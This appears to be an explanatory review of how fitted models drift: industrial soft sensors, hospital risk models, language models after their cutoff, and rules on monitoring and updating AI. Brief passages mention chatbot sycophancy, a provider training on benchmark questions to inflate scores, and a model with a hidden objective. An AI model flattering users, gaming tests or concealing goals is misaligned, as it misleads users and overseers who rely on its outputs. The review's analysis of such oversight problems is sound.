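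Many turbines have no emission measurements to check a model against. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) considers a fleet in which one turbine has measured emissions and 56 others have only operating data. The proposed method uses the first turbine to learn how prediction error relates to signals such as the model's uncertainty and the input's distance from the training data. It then uses these signals to estimate how reliable each prediction is on the other turbines. If another turbine has worn differently but its inputs look the same, the signals will not change, so that turbine still needs some emission measurements.

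### Weighing the audits against the survey

Audits are better evidence of accuracy than survey opinions because they compare the model with a separate measurement and have a pass limit fixed in advance. The Japanese survey could not show whether the 29 percent who named process change had models that were wrong by 2 percent or 20. But audits test accuracy only a few days a year, and they would not have revealed that companies were losing the engineers who knew how to repair their controllers.

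Audits under the US rules are also not fully independent, because the plant's owner conducts them and can presumably choose a convenient time within each quarter. An owner who performs more than the minimum number of certification runs may exclude up to three from the calculation, as long as at least nine remain. For a continual compliance model, both limits apply separately at each load. The owner must still report the excluded runs, so a regulator can check whether they were the worst ones.

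### Whether a model update needs a safety review

A soft sensor that helps control a dangerous process may come under safety rules as well as emission rules. OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, introduced these safety rules in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences. They include a procedure called management of change, which exists because a small modification in one part of a plant can create a hazard elsewhere.

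OSHA requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any necessary modifications to operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. A "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification, is exempt.

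The paragraph on management of change does not mention software or fitted models, so whether it covers a model update is open to interpretation. Replacing a soft sensor's formula with a neural network that uses different inputs looks like a change in technology, especially if a controller acts on the result. A separate paragraph on maintaining equipment lists controls and sensors. That list applies only to maintenance, but it suggests that a model used in place of a sensor matters at least as much to safety as the sensor would.

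A routine bias update probably leaves the design unchanged if it stays within the limit approved in the original review, such as an automatic correction of 0.4 percentage points where the limit is 0.5. Full retraining is harder to classify because it can keep the model's form and inputs but reverse the sign of a coefficient, which would make a controller respond in the wrong direction. Reviewing every update would be impractical for a model that changes daily, but a plant could review the updating procedure once, limit how far the coefficients may move, and require a new review for any update that exceeds those limits.

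Operators would also need to know what has changed. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* advise that operating instructions describe the logic of control software, which may otherwise not be apparent to operators. They also call for operators to learn about changed procedures before the change takes effect. A new constant in a linear formula is easy to explain in a shift meeting, but a retrained network may behave differently only in conditions nobody has tried yet.

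OSHA requires employers to certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance with these rules. At least one person who knows the process must take part in this audit, but auditors check whether the procedures are adequate and followed, not whether a soft sensor's estimates are correct. A plant could therefore document every model update properly and still run on an inaccurate model.

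Management of change also misses some common causes of drift. Heat exchangers foul and catalysts decay without anyone authorizing it, so neither starts a review. Replacing a thermometer with one of the same type needs no review either, because the new one satisfies the design specification. But the replacement makes a soft sensor wrong that same day if engineers had retrained the model on the old thermometer's faulty readings.

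## How learned models decay in other fields

Models used by airlines and hospitals, like those in industrial plants, meet conditions that differ from their training data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, compared how models age in four fields. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, patient delays at four clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They fitted four kinds of model to each: penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks.

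Vela and colleagues defined a model's age as the time since its last training. In each trial, they picked a random date, trained a model on data from the year before it, and tested the model a random number of days later. The score was the later mean squared error divided by the error at training time, so a ratio of 2 means that the typical error has grown by about 41 percent. They report degradation in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but do not state how large an increase had to be to count, so the figure may include small ones.

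"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" concludes that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon that data drift can trigger but cannot fully explain, partly because the datasets were chosen to have no abrupt changes in the target. This goes too far, because if P(x, y) stays the same, a fixed model has the same expected error at any age. A systematic increase in error therefore means that the data have changed, even if a plot of the target looks steady. The same change can still affect one model more than another. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate. Covariate shift can have this effect when one of the models has the wrong form. For example, a random forest averages the outputs in its training data, so it cannot predict a stock price above the highest one it has seen, whereas a linear model can follow a rising price.

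The one-year training window probably accounts for some of the ageing. A model trained on only one summer cannot separate the effect of summer from other changes in those months. When Vela and colleagues cut the window to three months for a neural network on weather data, the network's errors followed a stronger yearly cycle and reached higher peaks. They did not repeat the whole comparison with longer windows, so it is not known how much of the 91 percent would remain.

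Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study. Its datasets also overlap in what they measure, since 15 airports in one country share storms and 11 stocks share a market. Labels arrived within about a day, and the models could not influence the labels because the researchers replayed stored records. The study is good evidence that ageing is common under these conditions, but it does not show how often deployed models fail.

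### Hospital risk models over ten years

Hospital models are closer to soft sensors because the outcome needed to check a prediction can take days or weeks to arrive. Researchers judge these models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than one who does not, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent should have the event.

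A model can keep its discrimination while its calibration deteriorates. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on the next nine years. The models predicted kidney injury acquired in hospital, so the label became available during the patient's stay. All seven kept their discrimination but increasingly overpredicted risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that their AUROC was roughly 0.75 and that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

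Much of this error resembles an offset in a soft sensor. But the relations between individual predictors and kidney injury also changed. Over the same period, overprediction grew in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same work, Davis (2017) found that one form of penalised regression drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting deaths, so a simple model does not always degrade faster.

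EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated mortality in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports, from 317,292 operations, that average predicted mortality rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent over that period while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Since the formula was fixed, its higher predictions mean that patients' recorded risk factors had worsened, which is a change in P(x). P(y|x) had also changed, because patients with the same risk factors had become less likely to die.

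### What updating repaired

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked models with and without updates, using data from 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, so labels took up to a month to become available. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study was retrospective, so the models had no effect on treatment.

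Three models, one each for mortality, pneumonia and readmission, lost accuracy and calibration when they were not updated. To trigger updates, a drift detector monitored calibration error and raised an alarm only when that error grew. The software then kept the model, corrected its offset or recalibrated it more flexibly. Over ten years, it updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates stabilised calibration in the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. In the readmission model, they restored both accuracy and calibration.

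The readmission model also shows why one measure of performance is not enough. As the actual readmission rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 percent, the original model's overall accuracy declined, but it identified a larger share of the patients who returned. A model that overpredicts would be expected to do this, because more patients cross a fixed threshold, including more who will not return. Updating the model restored its accuracy but reduced the share of readmissions it identified to below the initial level.

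A single correction for everyone can also fit the largest group best. Men accounted for 91 percent of the operations. In the pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women, and the updates improved it more for men. The model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating helped both groups but did not close the resulting gap. A soft sensor that uses one bias update for two operating modes could have the same problem. Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

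### Four systems in use

Those models were never in use at the hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. The table gives values before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and a lower slope means that the predicted risks are too extreme, with too large a gap between high and low ones.

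| System | Delay of labels | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently failed before discrimination did. The first two systems fit this pattern well, but the scan-based system does not, because its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months.

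Calibration fell most when more inputs were missing or late, and the decline had little connection with changes in patient demographics. On the wards, the missing inputs included recent vital signs and pending laboratory values. This is closer to an instrument problem than to process drift, because patients may respond to illness as before while their records are less complete. It can still be concept drift for the model. Missing inputs can be counted immediately, so the count can give a warning weeks before the labels do. The evidence is limited because it comes from one author and one organisation, the systems are anonymous, and the associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline.

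### Hospital models that barely decayed

Some hospital models show little decay. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury using about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones up to 2021. The AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any model. For kidney injury at one hospital, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the researchers found no loss of net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones.

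The COVID-19 pandemic caused no surge of alerts in these tests. Elsewhere, according to Davis and colleagues' 2025 study, alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43 percent early in the pandemic, and the hospital temporarily switched the model off. Several of the researchers on the German study work for Dedalus HealthCare, which develops such models. The tests covered three or four years, a short period compared with the VA studies. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from diagnosis codes, which were assigned only at discharge. As in the VA studies, the models could not affect the stored outcomes.

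In Hong Kong, a ten-year-old model ranked patients almost as well as a new one. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all of them on 2018 data. The AUROC was 0.852 for the 2008 model, 0.878 for the 2017 model, and highest, at 0.881, for the 2013 model. However, the kind of overprediction that Davis and colleagues found would not lower the AUROC, because multiplying every predicted risk by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

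Such stability can occur when changes in individual risk factors cancel each other out, as some did in a registry of intensive care units in Silesia. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, which a new baseline risk can correct, from structural drift, in which the coefficients change. Engineers make nearly the same distinction between an offset and a change of slope. Between 2010 and 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death changed significantly, yet the fitted model kept its discrimination, its calibration slope stayed near 1, and mainly its baseline became wrong.

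Other models decay badly over a similar period. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) used public hospital records to reconstruct commercial approaches to predicting sepsis. One reconstruction was a neural network built on the inputs of a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. In a decade, the network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to chance. Because the network was a reconstruction, this result does not show how Epic's own product performed.

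### When treatment changes the labels

A deployed hospital model is meant to change what happens to patients, which can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of these 100 would deteriorate, along with 10 of the other 900, so 40 percent of the alerts would be right and they would catch 80 percent of the cases. If doctors treat everyone with an alert and prevent half of the 40 cases, only 20 percent of alerts will look right in the records, and they will seem to have caught 20 of 30 cases, or 67 percent, even though the model and the patients are the same.

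In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect on a published hospital model. They added treatments after some of its alerts and changed some bad outcomes to good ones. The measured AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and effective, although the model's true performance did not change. In further simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured share of cases caught was about 40 percent too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65 percent too low.

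They also derived a correction. Let D be the bad outcome, A an alert, and C the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model has caused. Then

true share of correct alerts = P(D|A) − C/P(A)

In the invented example, the model cut bad outcomes from 50 to 30 per 1,000, so C is −0.02. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the original value. A hospital cannot observe C directly, so it has to estimate how many more patients received treatment because of the model and how well that treatment works. The estimate will be wrong if, for example, doctors gave the treatment mostly to sicker patients and the records do not show how sick they were. The formula also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

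Retraining on such records can undo the benefit. In the example, a retrained model would learn that patients like those 100 have a risk of 20 percent instead of 40. If the alert threshold is 30 percent, the alerts stop, doctors no longer give the extra treatment, and the cases it had prevented return. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals". This is a case of performative prediction and resembles the reactor whose bias updates moved its own controller.

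A model can also appear accurate because its predictions affect treatment, and this error is harder to notice. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10 percent, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a zero percent chance for similar patients. Its predictions match the records, even if ECMO would have saved some of these patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* derives the conditions under which a model does harm while its discrimination stays good,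 and finds that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign of benefit.

These are simulations, invented cases and theory. Field measurements are scarce, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. A hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients and compare outcomes, much as engineers add test moves to a controller's output. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on them.

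The same effect could explain part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured. The ward and sepsis systems, which prompted staff to act, lost the most calibration. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would lower the calibration slope, because their predicted risks would look too high. Kopanitsa mentions that treatment can contaminate labels but does not separate this from the effect of missing data.

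### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model with fixed weights faces two kinds of change after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change, which is concept drift. People also ask about events that happened after the cutoff, which is closer to covariate shift. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that increasing their size alone does not solve this. Luu and colleagues found in 2022 that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance across eight tasks. Another group gave the model the date as an explicit reference for its facts, much as Kaneko and Funatsu added time to a soft sensor's inputs.

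*TiEBe* (2025) tested several language models on notable world events. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell clearly for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cutoffs, most of which were in 2023 or 2024. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about the latest period. A refusal harms a user less than a confident wrong answer, much as a soft sensor is safer if it flags readings outside its training range. But Sabiá-3 also refused unusually often to answer questions about events before its cutoff.

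Tests of skill give less clear results, which depend on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the cutoff when a language model had written the questions from scientific papers. When models instead had to fill in phrases removed from papers' abstracts, most did visibly worse on papers from after their cutoff. This is probably because a model can recognise the original wording of an abstract it has seen, but not a rewritten question. If so, models do worse on newer papers because they lack this unfair advantage, and their skill may not have changed.

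Puzzles are useful here because their answers do not depend on the year. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine recent models on puzzles posted up to 2020 and on 56 puzzles from after the models' cutoffs. Every model scored lower on the newer puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7 to 60.7 percent and Grok 4.7 from 56.5 to 32.0, but only three of the nine drops exceeded twice their standard error. The fact that all nine scores fell adds little evidence, because the models were tested on the same small set of new puzzles, and a harder set would lower every score. *Puzzling-Bench* does not establish whether the newer puzzles are harder or the models had seen some of the older ones in training. Neither explanation would be concept drift, because the relation between a puzzle and its answer would not have changed.

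How long labels take to arrive depends on the question. An election result is public within days, while a new set of puzzles may take years to collect. In all these tests, the researchers fixed the questions and correct answers in advance, so the models could not influence them.

### When the provider changes the model

Users of an online language model may also see its behaviour change because the provider has replaced or altered the model, which is different from drift in the model's environment. The equivalent in a plant would be a supplier changing a soft sensor's formula without changing the name shown on the screen.

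*GardenBench* (2026) gives small, inexpensive tests to language models every day. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dropped slightly between 26 and 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing is consistent with the change causing the drop, but one slight drop is weak evidence, and other models' scores also fluctuated from day to day. Chance alone can cause such fluctuations. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and each day's test has 100 new questions, the difference between two days' scores has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

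Even a real change in a model need not be a decline, because an update can improve performance on one task and harm it on another. James Zou of Stanford University, who co-authored an earlier study of changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Repeating exactly the same questions helps testers tell whether the model or the world has changed. If the correct answers have stayed the same, a drop in score larger than chance must come from the model or the software around it. The testers already know the answers, so they don't have to wait for labels. However, a provider could train a new version on the questions, which would raise the score without improving the model in general.

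## What plant practice implies for maintaining and overseeing AI

Plant engineers have kept models useful for decades despite drift, and five of their practices might carry over to AI systems in hospitals, offices and online services. Each practice works in plants because of conditions that other deployments may not share.

### Keep a reference that does not depend on the model

A catalyst can wear without changing any instrument reading, so plants check their soft sensors against laboratory results. The check is useful because the laboratory's errors are unrelated to the model's.

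People can destroy that independence by accident. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes a common arrangement in which an operator must accept each laboratory result before the software uses it to correct the soft sensor. This keeps out laboratory mistakes. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the soft sensor reads 1 percentage point too low, laboratory results scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the operator rejects any result more than 1 point above the estimate. The operator then rejects half of the results, and the rest average only 0.6 points above the estimate, so the software corrects too little. People who review an AI system's answers can introduce a similar bias if they see each answer before forming their own.

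Many AI deployments have no laboratory value at all. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the US standards institute. They list missing reference data among the main obstacles, because correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Several substitutes exist:

| Substitute | Example of use | Main weakness |
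|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | hospital readmission, loan default | slow, and the model may have changed the outcome |
| Blind expert review of a random sample | summaries of medical records | expensive, and experts disagree |
| Automatic check | software that must pass tests | covers only part of the quality |
| Fixed questions with known answers | detecting a change in the model | misses changes in the world |
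| Second AI model as judge | large volumes of text | may share the first model's errors |
| User feedback | chatbots | comes mainly from unhappy users |

Blind review of a random sample of the model's answers is the closest equivalent to a plant's laboratory tests. If reviewers check 200 answers a week and 5 percent are wrong, the weekly figure has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a rise to 7 percent could be due to chance. Over ten weeks, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and a sustained rise of that size becomes clear. A second model can review far more answers than people can, but people still have to check a sample of its verdicts to estimate how often it is wrong.

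Open-ended work can still be checked against a reference if reviewers agree on what matters. Two good doctors will summarise the same record differently, but they should agree on whether a summary gives the right drug and dose. Reviewers can measure their own precision by judging some cases twice. Laboratories aren't perfect references either, and Siang and colleagues describe laboratory devices that slowly drift until somebody recalibrates them. Where reviewers can't agree on anything that matters, as may happen with strategic advice, nobody can measure drift, which is a reason to rely on the model less.

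### Steady output does not show that a model is sound

When the controller in the reactor example acted on the soft sensor's estimate, the displayed conversion stayed on target while true conversion fell. An error can go unnoticed in this way when people or software act on a model's output and their actions affect the evidence about whether it was right.

Many AI deployments meet that condition. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. One measure of its success is a 25 percent reduction in downtime. If staff replace a part after every warning, downtime may fall even when half of the replaced parts were sound, and the records never show the false warnings as errors. CISA names premature replacement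 as a risk, and the plant could measure it by inspecting the parts it removes. A hospital has no such way to check whether a treated patient would have recovered anyway.

For a system like this, CISA suggests using statistical process control to find outliers in the predicted downtime. That would catch a broken input or a sudden change in the predictions, but it would miss a switch to a supplier whose bearings fail at lower vibration, because the readings, and therefore the predictions, would look normal until the generator stopped.

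Acting on a model's outputs also spoils the data for the next model. Siang and colleagues recount an example from the control engineer John MacGregor. In a distillation column, returning more condensed liquid to the top makes the product purer. The plant's records showed the opposite correlation, because the controller and the operators returned more liquid whenever purity was low. A model trained on those records would recommend the wrong action. Similarly, if doctors give a treatment mainly to the sickest patients, hospital records will make it appear harmful.

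Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check whether each controller was in automatic or manual mode before using its data. The equivalent for an AI system would be a record of whether staff followed, changed or ignored each recommendation, kept alongside the inputs and outputs that CISA recommends logging. An analyst could then compare outcomes between those groups, although the comparison could mislead if staff overrode the model mostly in unusual cases.

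Checking steady models takes time, and most of them are probably fine, so the frequency of checks should depend on how fast the error can grow. If the error can grow by 0.1 points a day and the plant can tolerate 2 points, the interval between reference measurements can be 20 days minus the time the laboratory needs. This reasoning fails for an online model that its provider can replace overnight. A company that depends on such a model has to test it after every announced release, and regularly in between in case of unannounced ones.

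### Choose between scheduled review and self-updating

Most plants in the 2009 survey used formulas with fixed coefficients, and few control engineers trusted controllers that tuned themselves. Zong and colleagues point out that changing a validated soft sensor can also void its certification. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that medical AI devices then on the US market were also "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use.

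A frozen model loses accuracy between reviews. Suppose its error grows by d points a month and engineers reset it to zero every R months, so that the average error is d·R/2. If each point of error costs k a month and each review costs C, the total monthly cost is

k·d·R/2 + C/R

This is lowest when

R = √(2C/(k·d))

If d is 0.2 points a month, k is €5,000 and C is €12,000 (all invented figures), the best interval is 4.9 months and the total cost is about €4,900 a month. Drift four times as fast halves the best interval. The formula assumes that drift is steady and that harm is proportional to the error. If a small excess could cause an explosion, engineers should instead set the interval so that the error stays within the safety limit.

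A model that updates itself avoids the wait, but it needs prompt, mostly correct labels and inputs that vary enough to reveal the relation. Some AI deployments meet these conditions. A model that forecasts electricity demand, for example, receives the correct answer within hours. A chatbot that retrained itself on its users' ratings would have much worse labels, because users may rate a pleasant wrong answer above an unwelcome correct one. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted ways to monitor sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to favor pleasing answers over correct ones.

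A language model's answers can change even when its weights are frozen, because its developers may still change the instructions it receives, the documents it searches or the software it can operate. A team that wants a fixed version of the system has to record all of these together.

On this choice, CISA advises owners to maintain a "known good state" to which they can return, but also to update their models continuously with new plant data. It also recommends validation in simulated environments before deployment, so its advice fits frequent tested releases better than a model that updates itself. But even frequent releases are a mistake in a stable process. Bakirov and colleagues replayed archived data from an industrial drier and found that leaving the model unchanged was usually the best response to new data.

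Scheduled review works poorly for fraud or spam detection, where opponents change their methods on purpose and a model reviewed every quarter may be useless by the second week. Automatic updating works better there. People can still review the updating procedure, limit what it may change, and keep some confirmed cases out of the training data to measure whether the updates improve the model.

### Limit each update, test it and keep the earlier version

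Plants limit even the simplest update, a bias correction. According to Siang and colleagues, engineers usually filter it so that a large change in the estimate does not jolt the controller. A bias is a single number, so its change is easy to measure. A neural network has no single number that shows how much its behaviour has changed, because small changes to many weights can have a large effect. For a large model, it makes more sense to limit changes in its answers than changes in its weights.

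Suppose a company runs 1,000 stored typical requests through the old and new versions of a language model, and 90 answers differ in substance. The update may not have caused all 90 differences, because language models may answer the same request differently each time. If two runs of the old version differ on 40 requests, the update probably accounts for about 50 of the 90. Reviewers can read all 90 and judge whether the new answers are better. The stored requests should also include conditions that have not occurred lately, since a model can improve on this month's cases while getting worse on last winter's.

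US rules for medical devices contain a detailed version of this practice. Normally, a manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to an AI-enabled device. A law of December 2022 lets FDA authorise planned changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the manufacturer's plan should contain:

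- a description of each change, including whether people or software will make it, how often, and whether it will be the same on every device;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, with pass criteria fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how to reduce the risks.

FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and signal may qualify, but most changes to the device's purpose would be too hard to judge in advance. For automatic updates, FDA suggests setting boundaries on what the software may change. The current edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

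Small losses can add up even when each update is limited. If each of ten updates is allowed to lower the share of sick patients a model identifies by 0.5 percentage points, the last version could be 5 points below the original. Testing each version against both the original and its predecessor would reveal this. Under a related safeguard in US law, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one already on the market must use the version of the marketed device that existed before any changes under a predetermined change control plan. A changed version can serve as the standard only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

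A hospital can keep an earlier version of a model that runs on its own computers, but a company that rents access to a language model loses the old version when the provider withdraws it. CISA recommends contracts that let plant owners switch AI features on and off. It also advises owners to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation. An earlier model may be out of date, so engineers should test it on recent cases before they switch back.

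Limits can also block the large correction that a plant needs most, as they did in Zong and colleagues' tests of ROAM. But a limit needs to apply only to changes the software makes on its own. If the evidence supports a bigger change, the software can pass the case to an engineer, who can first check for a faulty thermometer or a bad laboratory result. Urgent security repairs are harder to handle this way because the weakness stays open during testing. The provider may have to install the repair after a short test and finish testing afterwards, keeping the old version ready in case the repair does more harm than the weakness.

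### Pay for upkeep and for people who understand the model

The companies in the 2009 survey named passing on engineering skill as their main difficulty in maintaining predictive controllers. Siang and colleagues argue that soft sensor researchers pay too much attention to accuracy and too little to how long a model lasts. In their experience, plant staff typically prefer a durable model to a slightly more accurate one that needs frequent repair.

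The cost formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is worth giving up for a model that drifts more slowly. Halving the drift to 0.1 points a month lowers the best monthly cost from about €4,900 to €3,460. At €5,000 per point, the saving of about €1,440 would offset a constant extra error of 0.29 points. If the slower-drifting model's extra error is smaller than that, it costs less overall, but a developer who compared only launch-day errors would choose the other model.

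Maintaining a model takes money and someone who knows both the process and the model. At a refinery, the engineer who maintains the soft sensor can walk to the column and ask the operators what changed. With a commercial AI system, the provider knows the training data and the customer knows the conditions of use, and both may be reluctant to share everything. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed. A customer who sees only a model's answers is in a similar position to that team when the answers start to go wrong.

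Rao and colleagues also found that the cost of monitoring can discourage organisations from doing it, and that qualified staff are hard to hire. One workshop participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could miss problems and become overconfident. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It recommends teaching them to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. A plant that sets a threshold for returning to manual operation also needs people on each shift who have practised it.

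AI may come to do much of this work itself. It can already review more answers than people can, which matters for a service with millions of users. The diagnostic program at Sumitomo Chemical suggests a sensible division of labour, in which software picks out suspect valves and people inspect them. A monitoring model can similarly pick out answers for people to inspect. If both models come from the same provider, they may share blind spots, so people should also inspect some answers that the monitor did not flag. The inspectors need to know what the system is for, what normal results look like and what has recently changed around it, but they do not need to understand every weight in the network.

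### What the rules ask for in late 2026

The US audits of emission models combine a fixed schedule, a reference method separate from the model, a numerical limit, and a duty to recertify after failure. None of the main AI rules or guidance documents contains all four.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, then collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the instructions and inform the provider of risks. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment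 do not count as substantial. Providers of such systems must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

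| Rules or guidance | What they ask for on drift | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | lifelong analysis of performance, for high-risk systems | the provider, supervised by public authorities |
| FDA change plans | tests of each planned change, with monitoring where applicable | FDA reviews the plan, the manufacturer tests the changes |
| CISA guidance | monitoring and thresholds for reverting, all voluntary | the plant's owner or operator |
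| Rao and colleagues' report for NIST | nothing, since it only describes open problems | nobody |
| US emission rules | scheduled accuracy tests with a numerical limit | the plant's owner, using a reference method |

A change plan makes it easier to repair a drifting medical device, but a manufacturer does not have to submit one, and FDA's guidance is not binding. Once FDA authorises a plan, it does not intend to review again whether the changes made under it were adequate, so the quality of the manufacturer's own tests matters a great deal.

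CISA comes closest to plant practice in its advice on alternative sensors and on reverting to older systems. But it defines model drift too narrowly. It attributes the loss of accuracy to new data that the training data did not represent, and adds that changes to production can affect performance. An owner who followed only the first part of that definition and watched just for unfamiliar inputs would miss a worn catalyst.

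Rao and colleagues' workshops show that general AI monitoring is still far from an audit. Participants asked "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" and whether anyone had established a baseline of performance. Without a baseline, an auditor has nothing to compare the present error with. Participants also asked how far a company can be trusted to monitor its own compliance. The emission rules share this weakness, since the owner runs the audit, but they prescribe how to measure the exhaust and what result counts as a failure.

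Applying the emission audit in another field may require a much larger sample. Suppose an auditor applies the emission formula, RA = (|d| + c)/M, to a model's readmission predictions for 2,000 hospital patients. If 8 percent return and the model predicted 8.6 percent, d is 0.6 points. Because each patient either returns or does not, the differences have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so c is 1.96 × 27/√2,000, or 1.2 points. RA is then 22 percent, more than twice the strictest emission limit, and two thirds of that is sampling uncertainty. The audit would need about 70,000 patients to reach 10 percent with the same average error. Nine runs are enough at a smokestack because each one compares two continuous measurements that are already close together.

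A national hospital system could supply 70,000 patients in a reasonable time, which one hospital could not. The 2025 study of surgical risk models by Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. A regulator could pool results from every hospital that uses the same model, though pooling can hide a failure at one site. The regulator would also have to account for readmissions that the model's own alerts prevented.

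### Where the comparison breaks down

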